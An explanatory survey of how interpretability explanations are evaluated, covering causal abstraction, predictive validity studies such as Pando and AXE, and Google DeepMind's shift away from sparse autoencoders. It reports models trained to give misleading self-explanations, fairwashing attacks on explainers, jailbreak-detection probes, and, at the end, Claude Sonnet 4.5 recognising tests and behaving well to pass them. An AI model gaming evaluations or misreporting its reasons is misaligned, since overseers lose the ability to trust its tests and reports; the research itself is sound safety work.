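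A researcher can make network B pass this test by redefining its variables. The researcher keeps B's first unit but replaces the second with a new variable, "B's two units agree". When B runs normally, this variable is true exactly when the second pair matches, so it seems to correspond to A's second unit. The researcher then repeats the experiment, setting the first unit to "differs" while holding the new variable fixed. B's two units previously agreed, so the researcher has to switch the answer unit from "yes" to "no" to keep them in agreement. Network B now answers "no", as A did, but the definition of the new variable supplied the comparison that B never makes.

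### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

Researchers who look for algorithms inside networks usually rely on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always produce the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends the theory as a protection against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

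The map is necessary because a trained network rarely keeps each variable in its own neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a version of the shapes puzzle. Earlier work could not match its neurons directly to the steps of A's algorithm, but succeeded after rotating a layer's activity, which means describing the same activity along new axes. Distributed alignment search, which did best in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, learns such a rotation.

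Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every output can be produced from some state of each layer.
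- The algorithm's steps can be arranged in the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since a layer's activity still identifies the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input and calculate any variable the algorithm needs. After an intervention, the map can set the layer to a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The redefinition of network B was a small example of this.

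Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using reversible neural networks as the maps. On the shapes puzzle, they matched A's algorithm to a randomly initialised network with over 80% accuracy on swaps. They also tested sentences of the Mary and John kind, with an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot complete the sentences. A high score on these swaps is therefore no evidence that the model contains the algorithm, unless the map is restricted in some way.

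Rotations gave a more sensible result. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their score roughly followed the model's success at the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout, even before training started.

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly, so testing on new names would have exposed at least some of these matches. But the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, which means an ordinary held-out test would not have been enough.

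### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear maps. This restriction excludes the redefinition of network B, because whether two on/off units agree is not a weighted sum of their values. The general theorem also no longer applies.

The reply concedes that the test's result depends on an assumption about how networks store information, which the test cannot check. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, though they knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to believe the features are linear. Without such a reason, a researcher who uses only linear maps may miss a real variable, while one who allows non-linear maps may find a variable that the network doesn't have.

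Even a linear map can seem to find a variable that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a feminine subject takes a plural verb ("The woman next to the counter are"). They trained an almost purely rotational map to find this rule in a Pythia model, and it seemed to succeed. The map had combined two unrelated directions in the model's activity, one that separates masculine from feminine subjects and one that shifts the verb from singular to plural. Swapping activity along the combined direction changed the verb, although the model never uses the subject's gender to choose it.

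The researchers got a similar result with a more plausible variable, the carry, which no method had convincingly found in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, which adds a linear change to two of the rotated axes, they did seem to find it in Llama 3.1. But deleting the two dimensions involved only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. With the same kind of map, they could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten. So they had found a way to control the answer rather than a variable the model needs. The researchers add that other parts of a model can sometimes make up for a deleted one, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof.

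They also suggest checking where ordinary inputs lie. In their map of real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. With the invented rule, masculine and feminine sentences were separated, but neither group lay in a region that changed the verb.

These checks weaken the sceptic's second premise. When the accepted criteria pass something absurd, researchers can work out why and add a test that would have caught it, so they are not limited to those criteria. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) instead starts with a valid abstraction and examines which changes of representation are guaranteed to keep it valid. A good answer would give people writing a standard a reason to allow some maps and not others.

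However, none of this guarantees a unique explanation. Finding a spurious match is a different problem from finding several matches, since a method's only match may be spurious and several matches may be genuine.

### Preferring simpler explanations

When several explanations pass, a researcher can choose the simplest. In the second XOR network, this narrows the four formulas that passed to two by removing those with a redundant step. It doesn't help the researcher choose between the two neurons that can hold the same signal. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity could settle the choice in general, and ask whether anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation for having one extra node.

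Simplicity also has several meanings. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Suppose one SAE describes a piece of text with 5 features from a dictionary of a million, and another uses 8 features from a dictionary of a thousand. The first description is simpler by number of features, but the second is simpler by number of bits. Picking out a feature takes about 20 bits in the larger dictionary and about 10 in the smaller one, so the first description needs about 100 bits and the second about 80, leaving out how active each feature is.

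Researchers can apply the same preference to maps, and report the score for maps of increasing complexity. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, maps with one or two layers eventually matched the algorithm perfectly, but only later in training. This result is more informative than the eight-layer map's score, which was high from the start. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies, a question that researchers who used probes also argued about for years without resolving.

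If researchers have to choose between two explanations by picking the simpler one, their experiments have not settled which is correct. The simpler one may also be wrong, because training doesn't necessarily remove redundant steps. If a network checks the same thing twice, an explanation that mentions only one check is simpler but less accurate.

### Descriptions at different levels

Some apparently rival explanations are compatible because they describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that people could correctly call stochastic gradient descent, Adam (a version of stochastic gradient descent), or Adam with a particular learning rate. Similarly, "it decides whether the two pairs are alike" is true of both network A and network B, while the more detailed "it compares the results of two comparisons" is true only of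 A.

The level also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network follows A's algorithm except that it treats one pair of different shapes as matching. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. The plain algorithm fits slightly less well, but it lets a researcher explain the network's wrong answer as the result of mistaking that pair for a match. Geiger and colleagues point out that the less exact description may sometimes explain more. A developer who wants to repair the network would probably agree, even though the version with the exception scores higher on a strict test of fit.

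If a model can be explained at several levels, it can have a single correct explanation only at a stated level, and perhaps not even then. Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour and the kind of explanation, so most of their competing explanations are at the same level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the map between one network and one algorithm need not be unique. Having two ways to map the same algorithm onto a network may be harmless for someone who wants to know what the network computes, but not for someone who wants to edit it.

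### Judging by explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long discussed how to choose between theories that fit the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their answers to interpretability, partly because two research groups published apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradict each other. They list "explanatory virtues", or properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, internal consistency, success on data the explanation was not built to fit, unification of separate observations, and appeal to general laws.

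Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation has it if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. If an added exception raises the first term by 3 and the complexity by 5, the explanation is better off without it. If the exception raises complexity by only 1, the original explanation was not yet as good as it could be. This penalises researchers who rescue a failing explanation with one exception after another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that SAE explanations often fail here, since researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without much justification.

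They judge that circuits do well on accuracy but badly on unification, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and seldom ask how it relates to others. They are more hopeful about compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a formal guarantee that the model achieves at least a certain accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives an exact guarantee, but it takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of how the model works. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof without weakening the guarantee much. The method would suit a standard because it can score an explanation without a known correct one to compare it with, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

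Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the virtues can conflict, for example when a simpler explanation is less accurate. They do not say how to weigh the virtues against each other, so two careful researchers could agree on every score and still prefer different explanations. The list is more useful for identifying what an explanation lacks than for giving it a single overall score.

### What a standard would have to state

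The sceptic's first premise is true of small networks and may well be true of large ones. The second is false for planted mechanisms, because people who train a network to follow a program under swaps know more about it than which explanations pass. It is doubtful elsewhere, because researchers keep finding new criteria. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because several explanations can pass while others fail. In the second XOR network, 52 of the 56 formulas failed.

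Because more than one explanation can pass the same tests, researchers should account for the alternatives when they write an answer key. For small planted networks, they could search for these alternatives and either add each one to the key or find an experiment that excludes it. They would also have to decide when two answers count as the same, so that a method isn't penalised for labelling a neuron's low level 1 instead of 0.

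A standard would also have to state which behaviour is to be explained, on which inputs and in terms of which variables. If the method uses a map, the standard should say which maps it may use, and require both a test on unfamiliar material, such as new names, and a score for a random network. For circuits, it should say which kind of circuit the method should return. Sheng and Fu extract three from the same network: a compact core that preserves the prediction, a wider graph that includes the surrounding connections, and a graph pruned until the loss reaches a fixed limit. A method that returns the core is not wrong just because it omits something that only the wider graph includes.

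Once these details are fixed, some questions have a single answer. For example, network B's answer does not change if someone reverses its first unit and leaves the other one alone. People can still disagree about which algorithm B uses, because someone can always propose another level or another map.

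## Predictive validity: judging an explanation by what it forecasts

People who disagree about which algorithm a network uses can still compare what their explanations predict. If one explanation implies that a model will refuse a given applicant and another implies that it will accept them, running the model shows which prediction is right. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true algorithm or agreeing on a level of description.

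### Validity in psychological testing

Psychologists had a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality, because they could not observe either trait directly. Much of their vocabulary for judging tests comes from Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict something observed separately, as when an aptitude test predicts which recruits will finish pilot training.

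A test has construct validity if it measures the attribute it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl called for evidence of this when no single outcome adequately defines the attribute. For a test of anxiety, a researcher might predict that scores will rise before an exam and fall after treatment, then check both. If a prediction fails, the test or the theory of anxiety may be wrong.

Later psychologists added incremental validity, the improvement a test makes over what people could already forecast without it. Suppose an air force wants to forecast whether recruits will finish training. Its forecasts are right 70% of the time using school grades alone, 69% using the aptitude test alone, and 71% using both. The test predicts well on its own, but adding it to grades improves accuracy by only one percentage point.

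All three ideas apply to interpretability. An explanation has predictive validity if it can be used to forecast what a model will do, and a metric has it if its scores forecast which explanations will help people. An explanation has incremental validity if people who have it forecast the model's behaviour better than people who have only seen examples of that behaviour. A faithfulness metric's construct validity is in doubt if it may be measuring something other than faithfulness, such as how unfamiliar the altered inputs are to the model.

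### People predicting a model

Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its outputs. They test this with forward simulation and with counterfactual simulation, in which participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model acting as a judge. That paper and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) apply simulation tests to language models' explanations of their own answers.

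A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so a participant asked to predict the model's output can read it off if the explanation appears next to the test input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They also measured how well people did without explanations, and made participants answer every question. They balanced the inputs the model got right with those it got wrong, so that nobody could succeed by guessing the true answer.

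The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again.

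Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. Prototype compares the input with a typical case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would change the output. Composite combines the other four. The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

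| | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. With twenty comparisons, about one false positive is likely even if no method helped, so the evidence for LIME and Prototype is modest. The evidence against the other methods is no stronger, because the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points either side of each figure.

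The students also rated how well the explanations revealed the model's reasons. These ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test, and Composite received some of the best ratings without clearly improving predictions. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people's opinion of an explanation is a poor measure of its quality.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the students always worked without explanations before working with them, so practice may have contributed to the gains. But practice would have raised the scores for every method, so it cannot explain why most of the gains were so small.

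Tests with people are also slow to run. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes training an algorithm to do the participants' task, so that researchers can identify promising explanations before recruiting anyone. One of the paper's checks compares the explanations that help the algorithm with those that helped the students in Hase and Bansal's study.

### Predicting a neuron's activity

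Researchers can test a description of a single neuron in much the same way. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of a text. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's real activity. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8.

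Researchers have since largely moved on to SAE features and to simpler tests, such as the automatic interpretability score. Heap and colleagues used random networks to show that a description can score well on that test without predicting anything that depends on what the model has learned. A description can also predict when a feature is active without predicting how that activity affects the model's output.

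### Predicting from similar cases

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, turn prediction into an automatic score for feature attributions, which they call AXE. They start from the idea that important features should predict the model's output better than unimportant ones do. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take one case and the few features that the explanation ranks highest for it.
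2. Find the most similar cases in the dataset, comparing them on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every case, and report the share of correct predictions.

The explanation determines which features count, so each case may have a different set of neighbours. AXE never alters an input, so evaluators don't have to choose replacement values or worry about unfamiliar inputs. Rawal and colleagues see this as its main advantage over metrics that perturb inputs. They show that no method can score better on such a metric than one that makes the same perturbations and minimises the same error. With squared error and a certain kind of random noise, for example, that method is LIME.

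Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on "fairwashing", in which a developer disguises a discriminatory model. Earlier researchers had built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and Shapley methods generate, so the explanations point to a harmless decoy feature. Rawal and colleagues recreated this attack in ten set-ups with credit and crime data, and checked whether each metric scored explanations that named the protected attribute higher than those that named a decoy. AXE did so in all ten. A metric that perturbs the top-ranked features failed in three, and one that perturbs the lowest-ranked features failed in seven.

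This is a weakness in the perturbation metrics, but the test suits AXE well because the attack exploits artificial inputs, which AXE doesn't use. The decoys were also fairly poor predictors of the models' decisions, with AXE scores between 0.68 and 0.77. A decoy that correlated closely with the protected attribute would be much harder for AXE to detect. On the invented lender's original applicants, the false explanation that names the district would score about 95%.

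*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, a follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), recommends AXE for telling apart models that perform similarly but work differently. AXE uses only the cases, the outputs and the explanation, so it cannot tell apart two models that give the same outputs on every case in the dataset, because any explanation gets the same score for both. Rawal and colleagues want this, because they hold that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs should not affect the score. That is reasonable for someone reviewing past decisions, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the model will do when the applicants change.

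### Pando: what a look inside adds

AXE doesn't need access to a model's internal activity, and neither do most of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) measured how much such access adds. They were concerned that researchers credit internal tools with discoveries that could have come from questioning the model, so they controlled what the model would reveal about itself.

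Zhong and colleagues began by generating decision rules at random. Each rule uses one to four of the ten fields in a description to reach a yes-or-no decision. In one scenario, a model decides whether to buy a car, given its brand, colour, price and so on. In the others, it chooses films or judges whether a request violates a policy. For each rule, they trained a copy of Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it made the right decision more than 95% of the time.

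They trained the models to explain themselves in one of three ways:

- **Faithful:** the model gives its decision and the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70".
- **None:** the model learns only to give decisions.
- **Misleading:** the model makes the same decisions as the true rule requires, but justifies them with a decoy rule that uses entirely different fields.

There were 20 models for each combination of scenario, number of fields and type of explanation, 720 in total. For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's decisions, usually with one tool's output for those inputs, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs, and the score was the share of the model's decisions it predicted correctly. Only the tool's output varied, so the difference from the score with examples alone directly measures incremental validity.

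| Added to the ten examples | No explanations | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

RelP (relevance patching) is an attribution method that changes how gradients pass back through the network. The logit lens translates the activity at each layer into the words it makes most likely. The 90% margins of error are about two points.

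The two attribution methods helped in every condition. None of the other internal tools gained more than half a point in any condition, and circuit tracing did worse than examples alone in two of the three. If the model explained itself faithfully, asking it for its reasons worked better than any internal tool. Zhong and colleagues asked by starting its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. Misleading explanations lowered the score to 73.1%, and GPT-5.1 then named decoy fields more often than expected by chance. The misleading explanations did not noticeably affect the internal tools.

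Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

0 ≤ gain ≤ √(I/2)

The gain is the improvement in the best achievable accuracy. I is the information, in natural units (nats), that the tool's output provides about the model's decision beyond what the examples and any explanation already provide. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most 5 percentage points, and if I is zero, so is the gain. The gain can't be negative for an ideal predictor, which can ignore useless information. GPT-5.1 is not ideal, and the circuit-tracing output was up to 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) long, which may be why GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with that tool than without it.

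### The baseline matters

RelP's gain of 4.7 points depends on how well GPT-5.1 uses the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that conflict with the examples and predicts by a vote among the rest. It has no access to the model's internals, but it scored 77.1% on models without explanations. Against this baseline, RelP's lead falls to 2.6 points, and on models with misleading explanations it is only 0.2 points. The program has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a decision tree, which is correct here but would be a guess for an ordinary model.

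With only three examples, RelP led by about 10 points on models with no explanations or misleading ones, and its lead shrank as the number of examples increased. An internal tool therefore has the most incremental validity when people can observe little of the model's behaviour.

### Why accuracy and field recovery diverge

Zhong and colleagues also used the F1 score to measure whether GPT-5.1's written rule named the right fields. This score combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. If the true rule uses four fields and the written rule names two of them plus one wrong one, these shares are 67% and 50%, and the F1 score is 57%.

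On models without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%, a gain of 16.8 points, while accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to thresholds. Suppose a model buys any car priced under $47,000. RelP points to the price, so GPT-5.1 names the right field and gets full marks. But if the closest examples are a car bought at $40,000 and one refused at $65,000, GPT-5.1 still has to guess the cut-off. If it picks the midpoint of $52,500, it will be wrong about every car between $47,000 and $52,500.

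This gets worse as rules become more complicated. A rule with four fields has 15 decision points, which can have different thresholds, and 16 end points, each with its own answer. If each end point is equally likely, about 52% of new inputs will lead to one that none of ten examples reached. Even someone who knew every field and threshold, but had to guess the answer in those cases, would be right only about 74% of the time.

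The results follow this pattern, with RelP's lead in accuracy falling from 6.5 points for rules with two fields to 3.6 for rules with four, while its lead in naming fields rose from 14.7 to 22.7 points. Random guessing gets about half the decisions right, so the two scores start from different levels. That explains only part of the gap between the two leads, because RelP also removed a larger share of the shortfall in the field score (about 44%) than in accuracy (about 19%).

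Zhong and colleagues established which fields a model uses by repeatedly changing one field, leaving the others alone and checking whether the decision changed. The field score therefore measures how well someone can forecast which changes to an input could change the decision, while accuracy measures how well they can forecast decisions on new inputs. An auditor checking whether a model uses gender needs the first kind of forecast, and would underrate RelP by looking only at accuracy.

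### Why most of the tools failed

Zhong and colleagues also examined the importance scores that each tool assigned to each field. For RelP, whether a field was in the rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores, while the identity of the field explained only 3%. For the logit lens, the identity of the field explained 47%, and whether it was in the rule explained about 2%. SAE features had a similar problem. A feature labelled "car brands and models" is active because the text mentions a brand, whether or not the brand affects the decision.

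Better use of the tools might have changed the result, so Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the system. After 78 versions, the system beat RelP by only one or two points of accuracy, and the agent had found no new source of information.

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder ones. As with planted circuits, this is only convincing if the test is easier in every way that matters to the tool. The SAEs were trained on the original Gemma model, so they may represent the newly trained rules badly. Mixing ordinary text into the training data, to keep the models closer to the original, did not significantly help. *Pando* also uses labelled fields and one small model, and auditors of a real system would choose their questions instead of accepting ten random examples. *Pando* is good evidence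 about how these tools perform on newly trained rules, but weaker evidence about what SAEs can find in a model's original knowledge.

### Metrics that forecast usefulness

A metric's predictive validity needs a separate test, since researchers often use a faithfulness score as a substitute for experiments with people. Colin and colleagues ran such a test with 1,150 online participants. The participants studied images with a classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heat maps from an attribution method. They then predicted the classifier's outputs on new images, without heat maps. The utility score is

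utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them,

combined over three sessions. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. One group received a heat map that highlighted visually striking regions without using the classifier, which works as a null baseline.

The first task used a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the background. The second used a leaf classifier that non-experts find hard to follow, and the third used a set of photographs, half of which the classifier gets wrong.

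| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking regions (null baseline) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

A method's usefulness depends heavily on the task. GradCAM was the most useful method on the first task and the least useful on the third, where no method helped. The overall ranking also depends on how one combines the tasks. Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful overall, although GradCAM has the higher average across the three tasks.

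They report that none of the faithfulness metrics they tried seemed to predict whether or when a method would help. Measures of how complex a heat map looks were better at predicting failure. This is serious for anyone who chooses methods by their deletion scores, but it doesn't show that the metrics are worthless. Each task has only six methods, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. No method helped on the third task, so the metrics had no usefulness to predict there. Psychologists have the same problem when everyone in a sample performs about equally badly, because even a good test will then correlate with almost nothing.

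The metrics may also measure faithfulness correctly without predicting usefulness, since a faithful explanation can be too complex for people to use. Psychologists would say that such metrics have construct validity as measures of faithfulness but lack predictive validity for usefulness.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar question about SAEs. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs a model's activity with a given number of active features. *SAEBench* adds tests of other abilities, such as separating related concepts and removing unwanted knowledge, bringing the total to eight evaluations. Across more than 200 SAEs, improvements on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, was slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts.

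The evaluations in *SAEBench* are mostly automatic tasks that are themselves proxies, like the usual measures. A poor correlation between the two shows that the usual measures don't predict performance on those tasks, but it doesn't show whether either predicts success in a real project.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues want researchers to hold interpretability to the standards of other sciences. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated runs and small changes lead to the same mechanism. And it should be predictive, which for them means stating what the model will do in conditions that nobody has yet tested. They judge four families of methods by these standards:

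| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that experts have chosen, such as features of a knee X-ray, then bases its output on those estimates. "Attention" here means treating the words a model attends to as an explanation. No family of methods meets all three standards.

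The table presents judgements without a scoring procedure that another group could repeat. Some verdicts also depend on how one reads the column headings. An expert who corrects a concept in a bottleneck model can often forecast how the output will change, so "No" under "Predictive" looks harsh. It makes more sense if "Predictive" means anticipating failures that nobody has thought to look for, which is how Lee and colleagues mostly use the term.

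The verdicts also apply to whole families of methods, although the evidence usually concerns single claims. For example, the claim that a particular SAE feature detects bridges is falsifiable, even if many other claims about SAEs are too vague to test. A standard would do better to apply the three criteria to each claim.

### New inputs, shifted inputs and interventions

Lee and colleagues give an example of an explanation that predicts well until conditions change. A model translates English into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine article for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article and has to decide whether it detects doctors or men. On data like the training data, both explanations predict the neuron's activity perfectly. Their predictions differ for a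 female doctor or a male nurse, so only such cases can show whether the model is choosing gender by profession.

Intervening on the neuron would not show which explanation is right. If the researcher forces the neuron to be active, the model chooses the masculine article under either explanation. This confirms the neuron's effect on the output but gives no evidence about what activates it. In other cases only an intervention helps, as with the two networks that gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the shapes puzzle.

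| Forecast about | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs of the usual kind | *Pando*'s 90 held-out decisions | Anything that correlates with the real cause may predict just as well |
| Shifted inputs | Sentences about female doctors | Researchers have to know which correlation to break |
| Interventions | Forcing a neuron to be active | The change may put the network in an unusual state |

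A failed forecast also needs careful interpretation when the inputs differ from those the explanation was based on, because the model may process them differently. Lee and colleagues cite an SAE feature for refusal that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. The explanation may have been true of chats and wrong only as a general claim. Researchers should therefore state which inputs an explanation covers before they test it. Otherwise, they can excuse any failure by narrowing the range afterwards.

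Conversely, a true explanation can predict badly because people can't use it. Suppose a model follows a rule with 15 thresholds, and people who are given the full rule apply it correctly 75% of the time. Others are given a rough rule that ignores most of the thresholds but agrees with the model on 85% of inputs, and they rarely misapply it. The rough rule would score higher in a simulation test.

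Researchers can separate the two problems by having a computer apply both rules. The full rule would then score 100% and the rough one 85%, while people using them would still score 75% and about 85%. The computer's score is evidence of whether the explanation is right, and the gap between 100% and 75% shows how much accuracy is lost because the full rule is too complex for people to apply reliably. A computer can easily apply a rule with thresholds, but someone first has to turn a circuit diagram or a list of SAE features into a forecast. *Pando* uses GPT-5.1 for that step, so its scores partly reflect how well GPT-5.1 interprets each tool's output.

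A standard for predictive tests could require researchers to write down their forecasts in advance and say who or what will apply the explanation. They would also report the gain over the best available method that uses the same examples without the explanation, since a weaker baseline makes the gain look larger. RelP beat GPT-5.1 by 4.7 points, but it beat a program that sampled decision trees by only 2.6. For a claim about what causes an output, researchers would also need at least one case where the explanation and its most plausible rival lead to different forecasts, such as which article the translation model will choose for a female doctor.

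## Practical usefulness as the test

A correct prediction of a model's behaviour may still be useless. Many researchers now want to judge an interpretability method by whether it helps people do something they otherwise could not, such as catching a model's lies or uncovering a hidden goal. They can then compare the method with any other way of doing the same task, including ways that don't explain how the model works.

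A false explanation can still be useful for some purposes, as the invented lender shows. Suppose a debt charity wants to open an office near the people the lender refuses. If it relied on the false explanation, that the model refuses people from the North, it would choose the right place, because 48 of the 50 refused applicants live there. But if one of those applicants moved out of the North because of the same explanation, the model would refuse them again.

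### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published largely negative results on SAEs. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs but had no list of a model's true features to compare them with. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, they should already make some easier task possible. They chose detecting whether a user's request is harmful, a task that other people care about.

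The usual tool for detecting harmful requests is a linear probe on the model's full internal activity. Smith and colleagues thought that a probe limited to a few SAE features might cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns. They trained both kinds of probe on activity from Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The final test used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

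The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the new prompts when given the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself, which suggests that the SAE discards relevant information.

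The SAEs did help in one way. The team used their features to discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and corrected this before comparing the probes. The correction probably helped the linear probes too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from using simple methods to look for accidental patterns of this kind.

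Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They would not have done so because of this experiment alone, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results with steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity) and with removing unwanted knowledge.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and asks other researchers to consider doing the same. It recommends that researchers start from a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, and choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal. By this standard, the team had spent much of 2024 on the wrong measure, the usual reconstruction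 score for SAEs, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible.

The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the simple steering vector, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

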